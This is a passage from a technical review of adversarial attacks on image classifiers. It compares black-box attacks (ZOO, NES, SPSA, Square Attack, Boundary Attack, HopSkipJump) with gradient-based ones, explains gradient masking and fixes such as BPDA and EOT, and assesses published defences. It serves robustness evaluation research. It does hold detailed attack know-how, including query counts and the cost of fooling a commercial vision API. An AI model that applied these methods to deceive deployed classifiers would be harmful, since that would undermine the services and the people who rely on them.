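On CIFAR-10, ZOO fooled the network on every picture with an average L2 change of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for Carlini & Wagner, but took 3.4 minutes per picture instead of 0.2. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 pictures within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, and its average change was about three times as large as Carlini & Wagner's. Making the same network label a bagel as a grand piano took 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries.

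Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, replaced single values with random directions through the whole picture. Their method, NES (natural evolution strategies), draws every entry of a direction $u_j$ from a Gaussian distribution and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_j)-F(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j ,$$

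where $F$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants and σ is 0.001. The estimate then takes the place of the true gradient in PGD. SPSA uses almost the same formula, but each entry of its direction $v_j$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\delta v_j)-f(x-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}\,v_j .$$

The linear model from the previous section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), shows why this works. Along the direction (1, −1, −1), the score rises by 2.5 per unit, so SPSA's estimate from that pair of queries is (2.5, −2.5, −2.5). The first two signs are right and the third is wrong. The directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) give the estimates (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), (3.5, −3.5, 3.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The four estimates average to exactly (2, −1, 0.5), the model's weights.

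Real attacks cannot average over every direction. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, in 25 pairs, for each estimate on pictures with 268,203 values. For a linear score, the cosine of the angle between such an estimate and the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. A step along the estimate therefore raises the score only about 1% as much as an equally long step along the gradient. The attack makes up for this by taking many steps, which is practical because each estimate needs only 50 queries.

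In their main test, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen label to each ImageNet picture, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When only the top probability is visible, the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original, using NES to keep the target class on top. When only labels are visible, the attack makes its own score by adding random noise to 50 copies of the picture and counting how many still get the target label. Each score then takes 50 queries instead of one, which explains nearly all of the 54-fold rise in the last row. The image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000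 queries in 2018, after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with all probabilities visible and about $6,500 with only labels.

### The 2018 comparison of SPSA, NES and ZOO

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used each of the three estimators to attack the same ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. The network's accuracy was 75% before the attacks. Each attack had up to 300 steps, and the table shows accuracy after the attacks as the number of differences measured per step increased.

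| Differences per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform almost equally well, as their formulas would suggest. ZOO does much worse, partly because of how it uses its queries. With 256 differences per step, it makes at most 76,800 updates to single values in 300 steps. A 224×224 image has about twice as many values, so at least about half of them never change. SPSA and NES change every value at every step, though many change in the wrong direction.

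The test also put ZOO at a disadvantage because it left out the enlarged perturbations and the focus on important regions, which ZOO's inventors had added for large images. On CIFAR-10, where images have only 3,072 values, all three attacks reduced accuracy to 0% with fewer than 32,768 queries per image. SPSA needed only 2,048 queries per image to bring accuracy below 5%.

Uesato and colleagues considered the choice of gradient-free optimiser relatively unimportant. Their table supports this for SPSA and NES but not for ZOO. An evaluator who tested this ResNet-50 with plain ZOO and 256 differences per step would have concluded that it was almost perfectly robust. The high settings require many queries, however. Each difference takes two, so 300 steps with 8,192 differences come to 4.9 million, although most attacks succeeded well before the last step.

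### Square Attack: keeping random changes that help

Random search tries a change and keeps it if the result improves. Square Attack uses this method to reduce the margin, $f_y(\hat x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(\hat x)$.

The L-infinity version begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts every colour channel up or down by the full budget ε, at random. It then repeats the following loop:

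1. Take the side length of the square from a fixed schedule, and choose a random position for the square.
2. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to every value in the square, then clip the values to within ε of the original and to the valid range.
3. Query the model. Keep the new picture if its margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Stop if the margin is negative.

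Step 2 keeps the perturbation at the edge of the budget. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a value has moved from 0.40 to 0.45. Subtracting 0.10 takes it to 0.35, the lower limit, while adding 0.10 takes it to 0.55, which clipping returns to 0.45. Apart from values near black or white, every value ends up exactly ε above or below the original, so the attacker only has to find the right pattern of signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful L-infinity perturbations usually change values by the full ε, as FGSM's always do.

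The square shrinks as the attack proceeds. On ImageNet it initially covers 5% of the picture, or 50 pixels wide on a 224×224 image. The schedule halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of the 10,000 iterations, so the final squares are 3 pixels wide. Large squares can lower the margin quickly at first, but later they would overwrite too much of a pattern that already works.

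Squares are well suited to attacking convolutional networks because the first layer slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. A change can affect that sum most when it covers every pixel under the filter. If the filter is 3×3 and an attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6×6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 4×9 rectangle 14, a 3×12 strip 10, and a 2×18 strip none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the shape closest to it always contains the most filter positions.

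The proof concerns the largest effect a change could have on the first layer, not its actual effect on the margin. If a filter's weights add up to zero, as in a simple edge detector, shifting all the pixels beneath it equally has no effect, so only the border of the square matters. The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time. Every version eventually succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet pictures they used to attack a ResNet-50.

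| Shape of the change | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

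Grouping the pixels made the largest difference, cutting the average from 339 queries to 73. Using squares instead of rectangles helped much less. The theoretical argument gives no reason to expect the same benefit for a model without convolutions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a version of the search with independent signs converges, but only if the loss is smooth and there is no perturbation budget. It converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the worst case. The proof does not cover the faster version that evaluators use.

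With a perturbation budget of 0.05, Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception-v3. Bandits, a gradient-estimating attack, averaged 727 and 957 on the same networks. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the initial stripes were enough to make the network misclassify at least half of the pictures. Any wrong label counted as success in these attacks, so their query counts are not comparable with the 11,550 queries NES needed to produce a particular wrong label.

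The proposals also explain some of the differences between random searches. SimBA, which trailed Square Attack in the 2026 tests by Krone and colleagues, makes only small L2 changes at each step. Its directions are at right angles to one another, so a later step cannot undo a poor one, whereas Square Attack can overwrite any part of the picture repeatedly.

### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump: searching with labels alone

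In a decision-based attack, the attacker cannot tell whether a small change has brought a correctly classified picture closer to being misclassified, because the label stays the same. Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with a picture that the model already labels differently from the original. This can be random noise or, if the attacker wants a particular label, any picture from that class.

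Each step has two parts and starts from a picture at L2 distance $D$ from the original. The attack first moves sideways to explore the boundary. It draws Gaussian noise, scales it to length $\delta D$, adds it to the picture and adjusts the result so that the distance to the original is still $D$. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves a small fraction $s$ of the way towards the original, which reduces the distance to $(1-s)D$. It keeps the result only if the label remains wrong.

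The attack adjusts both step sizes according to how often its steps succeed. Near a flat boundary, about half the sideways steps should land on each side. If far fewer than half keep the wrong label, the boundary curves too much at that scale, and the attack reduces the sideways step size δ. If too many moves towards the original fail, it reduces their step size $s$. The search ends when $s$ approaches zero.

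This procedure is simple but takes a lot of computation. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million forward passes per picture before the attack converged. Carlini & Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward. Boundary Attack reaches a change too small to notice long before it converges, so much of the computation goes into the final improvements.

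Boundary Attack wastes information when it rejects a step. The failed step shows which side of the boundary a point lies on, but the attack simply tries again. HopSkipJump uses both successes and failures to estimate a direction. It repeats three operations:

1. **Binary search.** The attack repeatedly halves the line between the current misclassified picture and the original until it has a misclassified picture $x_t$ very close to the boundary.
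2. **Direction estimate.** It adds $B$ random directions $u_b$, each of length 1, in turn to $x_t$ and records $\phi_b=1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct. With $\bar\phi$ for the average of these results, the estimate is

$$\hat v=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b ,\qquad \phi_b=\phi(x_t+\delta u_b).$$

3. **Step-size search.** It tries a step along this direction, starting with a length equal to the distance from the original divided by √t, where *t* is the iteration number. It halves the length until the label is wrong, then returns to the binary search.

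The estimate works because, at the boundary, some random directions lead into the wrong class and others lead back. The first count positively and the second negatively, so their sum tends to point straight into the wrong class. Far from the boundary, small steps all give the same label, so every $\phi_b-\bar\phi$ is zero and so is the estimate. The binary search therefore has to come first.

Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind ZOO, prove how accurate the direction is on average for a point exactly on the boundary. If $S$ is the margin with its sign reversed, $d$ is the number of values in the picture and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of $S$ can change, then

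$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat v],\nabla S\big)\ \geq\ 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S\|_2^2}.$$

The bound worsens as images get larger unless δ shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*, so the attack scales δ that way. A smaller δ requires a more precise binary search, but this adds few queries. In the L2 version, the search takes 18 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 26 on a 224×224 image. The direction estimate takes 100 queries in the first iteration and grows with the square root of the iteration number, so an attack with 1,000 queries completes only about five iterations.

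The table gives the median L2 distance between the original and adversarial images when any wrong label counts as a success. The CIFAR-10 figures cover 1,000 images and the ImageNet figures cover 100.

| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
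| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On both networks, HopSkipJump found smaller changes with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000. An evaluator who stopped after 5,000 queries would therefore get very different estimates of the ImageNet network's robustness from the two attacks, even though both use the same labels.

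The HopSkipJump paper also reports that the attack matched Carlini & Wagner on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the two attacks were given different tasks. HopSkipJump only needed to produce any wrong label, while Carlini & Wagner had to produce a chosen one, which it did with an L2 change of 0.96. When HopSkipJump also had to produce a chosen label, its median L2 change was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

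### How far query costs have fallen

Later decision-based attacks save queries by locating the boundary less precisely. *ADBA* (2024) compares random directions to find the one in which the boundary is closest. It tests pictures at the same distance from the original in two directions. If the model mislabels only one, the boundary is closer in that direction, so ADBA can skip the binary search that would locate each boundary precisely. It chooses the test distance using the median of the distribution of boundary distances, where the two directions are most likely to give different labels. ADBA outperformed four leading decision-based attacks on six ImageNet models.

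The 2026 figures cited earlier show that attacks that use scores can still need far fewer queries than those that use only labels. Part of this gap arises because Square Attack stops at the first adversarial example within a fixed perturbation limit, whereas Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump keep shrinking the perturbation. HopSkipJump can also be fast when the limit is large. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of its adversarial examples were within 8/255 of the original in L-infinity distance after 1,000 queries.

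### What each attack needs from the model

ZOO, NES and SPSA work only if they can measure the slope of the loss with small steps. Suppose a model adds a little randomness to its scores, so that one of the two scores ZOO compares is 0.001 too high and the other is 0.001 too low. With ZOO's step of 0.0001, this changes the estimated derivative by 10, which could easily be more than its true value. A step 100 times larger reduces the error to 0.1 but may miss fine detail in the loss. Rounding the scores can also make the estimate zero, because two nearby pictures may receive identical scores. Brendel and colleagues point out that some training methods create a plateau with sharp edges around each picture, which hides the slope from both numerical estimates and backpropagation.

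Square Attack needs only scores that show which of two images is closer to being misclassified, not a gradient. It also makes much larger changes than ZOO. Its first square on an ImageNet image covers 2,500 pixels and can move each value by twice the perturbation budget, so it may change the score where ZOO's tiny steps do not. But the attack accepts a change only if the margin falls. If rounding or a wide plateau gives every proposal the same score, the attack rejects them all and stays at its starting pattern.

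Multiplying the logits by 100 or rounding the scores doesn't affect a decision-based attack as long as the labels stay the same. Boundary Attack needs a misclassified starting picture and a path from there to a point near the original, but that path may end at a local minimum. When Brendel and colleagues attacked one picture ten times, the runs converged on two different solutions at similar distances from the original.

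HopSkipJump makes more assumptions about the classifier than Boundary Attack does, because its direction estimate relies on a fairly smooth boundary and consistent labels near it. On a classifier that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of each picture, the binary search had trouble locating the boundary, and Chen and colleagues had to make the search less precise. They also note that a service could hinder all decision-based attacks by limiting queries near the boundary, or by returning "unknown" when the model's confidence is low.

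## What theory says about which class should find more

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues, as Carlini and colleagues do, that white-box attacks should do better than black-box ones because full access includes query access. The argument is sound for the best attack at each level of access, but not for particular algorithms.

### The subset argument

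Let $Q$ be the set of attacks that only query the model, and $W$ the set of attacks open to someone with full access. Every attack in $Q$ is also in $W$, so the lowest robust accuracy that any attack in $W$ reaches cannot be higher than the lowest in $Q$:

$$\min_{A\in W}R_A\ \leq\ \min_{A\in Q}R_A .$$

The inequality still holds if both attackers have the same limited computing time. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks should perform "strictly better", but a larger set of possible attacks guarantees only that the best one is no worse than the best in the smaller set.

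We can't infer how other attacks in the two sets compare from how the best ones compare. Suppose PGD leaves a model with 60% robust accuracy and Square Attack leaves it with 50%. $W$, the set of attacks available with full access, includes Square Attack, so the best attack in $W$ leaves at most 50%, and PGD is not the best one for this model.

With unlimited computation, both minimums in the inequality would equal the true robust accuracy, because even an attacker who sees only labels could try every permitted version of a picture and find every adversarial example. In principle, therefore, both classes can find the same failures, and they differ only in what they find with a realistic amount of computation.

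Replacing "full access" with "gradient-based" does not make the ranking more useful. An attack that computes one gradient, ignores it and then runs a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack still counts as gradient-based, so the best gradient-based attack can't be much worse than the best gradient-free one.

Carlini and colleagues give a better reason to expect gradients to help. They consider optimisation-based attacks by far the most powerful because gradients provide so much information about the model. A query gives at most a list of class scores. But the extra information helps only if the gradients point towards an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues also warn that no attack is the strongest on every model, since each relies on assumptions about the model.

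### A test for gradient masking

Carlini and colleagues turn the subset argument into a two-part diagnostic test. On average over a dataset, gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones. On individual inputs, a gradient-free attack should very rarely succeed when the gradient-based attacks fail. The researchers regard a violation as strong evidence of gradient masking.

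The second part can reveal a problem that averages hide. In the invented example with 1,000 images, many gradient steps broke 520 and random search broke 490, so the averages look normal. If 480 of those images are in common, the gradient-based attack missed only 10 of the images that random search broke. If 400 are in common, it missed 90, almost a fifth.

Carlini and colleagues do not say how many exceptions are too many. Masking can cause them, but so can a gradient-based attack with too few steps, an unsuitable loss or faulty code. An evaluator can check for these problems by rerunning the attack with new random starts and another loss. If the second run breaks most of the exceptions, the first search was poor. For the exceptions that remain, Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for something they have in common and working out why the gradient-based attack misses them.

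A gradient can also be correct but misleading. Suppose a picture has a margin of 0.15, and darkening one pixel by 0.2 gradually lowers it to 0.10. Brightening the pixel by 0.2 first raises the margin a little, then lowers it to −0.05. The derivative at the original picture correctly points towards darkening, so PGD ends at 0.10 and fails unless a random start puts it past the hump. A single trial at +0.2 succeeds. Athalye and colleagues include defences that produce such landscapes in their account of masking, but ordinary networks can have local traps too, so the line between masking and a merely difficult search is not sharp.

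Passing the test does not rule out gradient masking, because the gradient-free attack may fail for reasons other than robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that a model can defeat score-based attacks by thresholding its outputs, and that the gradient-free attacks of 2019 did poorly against models with random components. They recommend running at least one score-based attack and one that uses only labels.

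### Three forms of masking and how attackers repair them

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows necessarily from how a defence works. They distinguish this from masking that a network learns during training, for example when its gradients come to point the wrong way. They describe three forms of obfuscated gradients and a way for an attack to overcome each.

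A shattered gradient does not exist or is incorrect. The usual cause is an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, though numerical errors can have the same effect. Many such defences clean the picture with a function $g$ before passing it to an ordinary classifier $f$. The cleaned picture must look much like the original, so $g(x)\approx x$. Athalye and colleagues use this fact in backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The forward pass runs the whole defence, including $g$, but the backward pass treats $g$ as if it returned its input unchanged:

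$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

The same method works for a layer deep inside a network, as long as the attacker can find a differentiable function that gives similar outputs. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

The approximation should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. With an exact forward pass, the attack uses the defended model's real output and approximates only the gradient.

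Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices, such as resizing each picture by a random amount. Suppose that the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel is 3 for half of the random choices and −1 for the other half. The average is 1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but a single sample has the wrong sign half the time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random choices $t$, using the identity

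$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

With 25 samples in this example, the average has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time, but each step requires 25 gradients instead of one. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to fix the random choice first and check that the attack works. If it still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it.

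Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that process a picture repeatedly before classifying it, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the repetitions. Multiplying 200 factors of 0.5 gives about 10⁻⁶⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and multiplying 200 factors of 2 gives about 10⁶⁰, which is too large to store. Athalye and colleagues use a change of variables here, since BPDA and EOT do not directly address the problem. They write the picture as $h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only pictures that the repeated processing would leave unchanged. The attacker can then skip the processing and follow the gradient of $f(h(z))$ with respect to $z$.

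BPDA and the change of variables require the attacker to understand the defence, and EOT requires the attacker at least to be able to sample the defence's random choices. Gradient-free attacks need less preparation. An evaluator can run Square Attack without knowing which layer makes the gradients unreliable, and if the attack succeeds, the evaluator has a reason to look for that layer.

### One example for every kind of attack

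A model with a single pixel is enough to show how the attacks differ. The pixel's value is 0.2, so every change δ from −0.2 to 0.8 keeps it valid. The perturbation budget is 0.2, and the model rounds the change to the nearest 0.1 before computing the margin:

$$\text{margin}(\delta)=0.15-\mathrm{round}_{0.1}(\delta).$$

The margin is 0.15 at the original picture, 0.05 at δ = 0.1 and −0.05 at δ = 0.2. Every δ from 0.15 to 0.2 therefore gives an adversarial example within the budget. The margin is constant between jumps, so its derivative there is zero.

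| Attack | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from the original picture | a derivative of 0 | stays at δ = 0 and fails |
| ZOO or SPSA with a step of 0.001 | margins of 0.15 and 0.15, so a slope of 0 | stays at δ = 0 and fails |
| SPSA with a step of 0.1 | margins of 0.05 and 0.25, so a slope of −1 | moves to δ = 0.2 and succeeds |
| Square Attack | a margin of −0.05 at δ = 0.2 | succeeds when it tries +0.2 |
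| Binary search on labels, from δ = 0.8 | wrong labels at 0.4 and 0.2 | succeeds after two queries |
| Transfer from a copy without rounding | a slope of −1 in the copy | moves to δ = 0.2 and succeeds |
| PGD with BPDA | a slope of −1 | moves to δ = 0.2 and succeeds |

The two failures come from different classes, while SPSA fails or succeeds depending on its step size. The outcome in this example depends on whether the attack tests points far enough away to detect a jump. ZOO does not use backpropagation, but with a step of 0.001 its estimate depends on almost the same tiny region as a derivative.

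PGD might also succeed by luck. A random start between −0.2 and 0.2 has a one-in-eight chance of landing in the adversarial range, and with five starts there is a 49% chance that at least one does. If ten pixels all had to land in such a range, one start would have about a one-in-a-billion chance. Random starts are therefore unlikely to help on a real picture when the gradient is zero everywhere.

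A small variation shows why BPDA keeps the exact forward pass. If the margin at the original picture were 0.12, an attack on the copy without rounding could stop at δ = 0.121, where the copy's label flips. The real model would round this change to 0.1 and keep the correct label with a margin of 0.02. BPDA would compute that margin in its forward pass and continue to 0.15, where the margin is −0.08.

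Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, and the original example has four of them:

- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.
- The attack does not reach 100% success even with no limit on the change.

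Neither FGSM nor PGD can move the input, so the fifth sign, a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, does not appear. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the signs may not cover every case of masking.

All the successful attacks end in the same range, from 0.15 to 0.2. Square Attack exposes an error in ordinary PGD's robustness estimate, but a suitably repaired gradient-based attack can find the same weakness. With a real model, the inputs have thousands of pixels and there are many possible adversarial examples, so it is harder to tell whether two attacks have found the same weakness.

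### Whether the classes find the same weakness

One approach is to compare the directions in which attacks change the input. The cosine similarity of two changes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small networks for which they could calculate the best direction exactly.

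The networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different features must overlap, so a change to one feature also affects others. Each input in the experiment lists the evidence for *k* classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses this list to *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *k*, and then computes a logit for each class. Because Stevinson and colleagues know the rule for the correct class, they can check that an attack has changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

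If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the vectors that read out the original and target classes, the change δ with the greatest effect for its L2 length satisfies

$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

In one illustration, three classes share two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. If class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2 instead, the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41, so the attack changes the evidence for class 3 most, although class 3 should have no bearing on a choice between the other two.

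Stevinson and colleagues then measured how closely three attacks matched the predicted direction. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average cosine similarity was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for Square Attack, while random directions average about zero. SPSA came closer, at 0.86, with 30 classes in 10 dimensions. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the vulnerability is not specific to gradient-based attacks.

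PGD's high score is expected. In a linear network, the predicted direction is exactly the gradient, with respect to the input, of the difference between the target logit and the original logit, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. The experiment mainly measures how well SPSA and Square Attack approximate the gradient without computing it.

Square Attack's lower score reflects a less efficient search for the same weakness that gradient-based attacks exploit. In a linear network, a change can make one class overtake another only by moving the input far enough along the gradient of the difference between their logits. If the shortest successful change has length $r$ and the attack's change has length $\ell$, success requires a cosine similarity of at least $r/\ell$ between the change and that gradient. An attack with a similarity of 0.55 can therefore succeed only if its change is at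 least about $1.8r$ long, so it misses inputs for which the budget allows a change of length $r$ but not $1.8r$.

Random search can stop as soon as the label is wrong, so there is little pressure to remove the wasted part of a change. The wasted part may also differ between runs. If two changes each have a similarity of 0.55 to the best direction and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is about 0.30.

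Using different norms can also lower the similarity. For the linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the best L-infinity change has a cosine similarity of 0.88 to the best L2 change. With many weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the similarity is about 0.80. Stevinson and colleagues specify L2 for PGD but give no norm for the other two attacks, so part of the gap might come from a difference in norm.

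Alignment also depends on an attack's goal. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested SimBA, a gradient-free random search, on a ResNet-50 and compared its changes with those of an attack aimed at a particular wrong class. The average similarity was 0.17 when SimBA accepted any wrong label, but 0.87 when it committed to a target class after about seven iterations. SimBA used no gradients in either case, so the low figure cannot reflect a difference between gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

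Even within a single PGD run, gradients may point in different directions. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found that gradients at successive steps had an average similarity of 0.76 early in the attack for a model trained with a budget of 0.1, but only 0.20 for one trained with a budget of 0.2. On the second model, a gradient-free attack could differ greatly from PGD's first gradient and still resemble a later one.

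Transfer attacks are another way to look for shared weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were unrelated to one another, 33% when the inputs came in linked pairs, and 98% when a single pattern linked all of them. Stronger links left the networks fewer ways to arrange their features, so the two networks in each pair became more alike. A transfer attack can therefore fail because the substitute arranges its features differently from the target, even if the target is just as vulnerable.

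It is unclear how far the superposition account extends to larger networks. Stevinson and colleagues also used PGD to attack vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how each attack affected classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the network had to represent its ten classes in two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training can increase superposition while making a network more robust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that superposition generally causes vulnerability.

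A more basic limitation of the experiment with all three attacks is that it used a linear network. Such a network has the same logit gradients everywhere, so it has no hidden weakness for a gradient-free attack to reveal. An evaluator could test for such a weakness more directly in a deep network by taking a successful Square Attack perturbation, removing its component along the gradient and checking whether the network still misclassifies the input. If it does, the evaluator could repair the gradient or start PGD near Square Attack's solution to see whether a gradient-based attack can reach the same failure.

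## Evidence from defences tested with both classes

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences had obfuscated gradients. Using the gradient-based methods BPDA, EOT and a change of variables, the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. In the same year, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which needs no backpropagation, to lower the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from three major conferences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, although the defences' inventors had attempted adaptive attacks themselves.

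*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) points out that AutoAttack had also overestimated the robustness of several of these models. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard test package, combines APGD, FAB and Square Attack.

A defence that resists PGD but fails against a gradient-free attack may have a weakness that gradient-based attacks cannot find, or the evaluator may have run PGD badly. The best way to tell which is to run several attacks of both classes on the same model.

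### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with a reward instead of the usual loss. Each network picks a label and earns a reward of 1 if it is correct. Half the time it samples the label from its own predicted probabilities, and half the time it picks any label with equal chance so that it keeps exploring. Training took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100.

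The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, L2, budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L-infinity, budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| PGD, L-infinity, budget 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| "Square" column of AutoAttack | 11.6% | 11.96% |

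Reinforcement learning appears to add about 51 points of robust accuracy under L2 PGD but only 1.3 points under APGD. Zou and colleagues conclude that it disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them. But APGD is also gradient-based, so the disruption affects only some gradient-based attacks.

The two runs probably had different budgets, so the fall from 55.77% to 16.71% does not measure how much better APGD is than PGD. The paper gives AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming a norm. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity budget of 7.0 would allow any picture. An L2 budget of 7.0 is also unlikely, because the ordinary network did better under APGD than under plain PGD, and an adversarially trained version did much better (24.87% against 4.96%). For all four networks, the APGD results are within 2.3 points of those for L-infinity PGD at 8/255, so AutoAttack probably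 used that budget.

The two versions of PGD allow a firmer comparison. If no value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by more than 16/255, the L2 length of the whole change is at most

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 3.48 .$$

Every image that L-infinity PGD can produce at 16/255 is therefore also within an L2 budget of 3.5. L-infinity PGD reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 4.18%, so the network's true robust accuracy at that L2 budget cannot be higher. L2 PGD with the same budget left the network with 65.52% accuracy, which means L2 PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 61% of the test images. Another version of PGD found those examples.

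Zou and colleagues confirmed this with a transfer attack at the larger L2 budget of 7.0. They computed adversarial examples on the ordinary network and applied them to the network trained by reinforcement learning, whose accuracy fell to 8.29%.

They explain PGD's failure by comparing the gradients at successive steps. The cosine similarity was about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the other, so each step there partly undid the one before. They also blame the small size of the gradients, but this is less convincing because their L2 attack divides each gradient by its length and so takes a step of 0.3 however small the gradient is. An attack that overshoots would be expected to keep reversing like this, and a smaller or adaptive step might have helped.

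The L2 attack also did poorly on some ordinary networks. A ResNet-18 with standard training kept 46.08% accuracy at an L2 budget of 7.0. Boytsov and colleagues attacked their own ordinary ResNet-18 on the same dataset with L-infinity PGD at 8/255, which limits the L2 size of any change to 1.74, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The two groups trained separate networks, but such a large difference suggests that the L2 attack was weak in general.

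The "Square" column may show accuracy after all four of AutoAttack's attacks, rather than after Square Attack alone. AutoAttack can run its attacks in sequence, giving each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The figures fit this reading, because the columns for targeted APGD and FAB are identical for all twelve networks that Zou and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, and no figure rises from one attack to the next. If so, 11.96% is the accuracy after all four attacks, and Square Attack broke a further 1.77% of the test images on the network trained by reinforcement learning and a further 1.98% on the ordinary network. The Square Attack results would then give no sign of a special weakness in the new network that APGD had missed.

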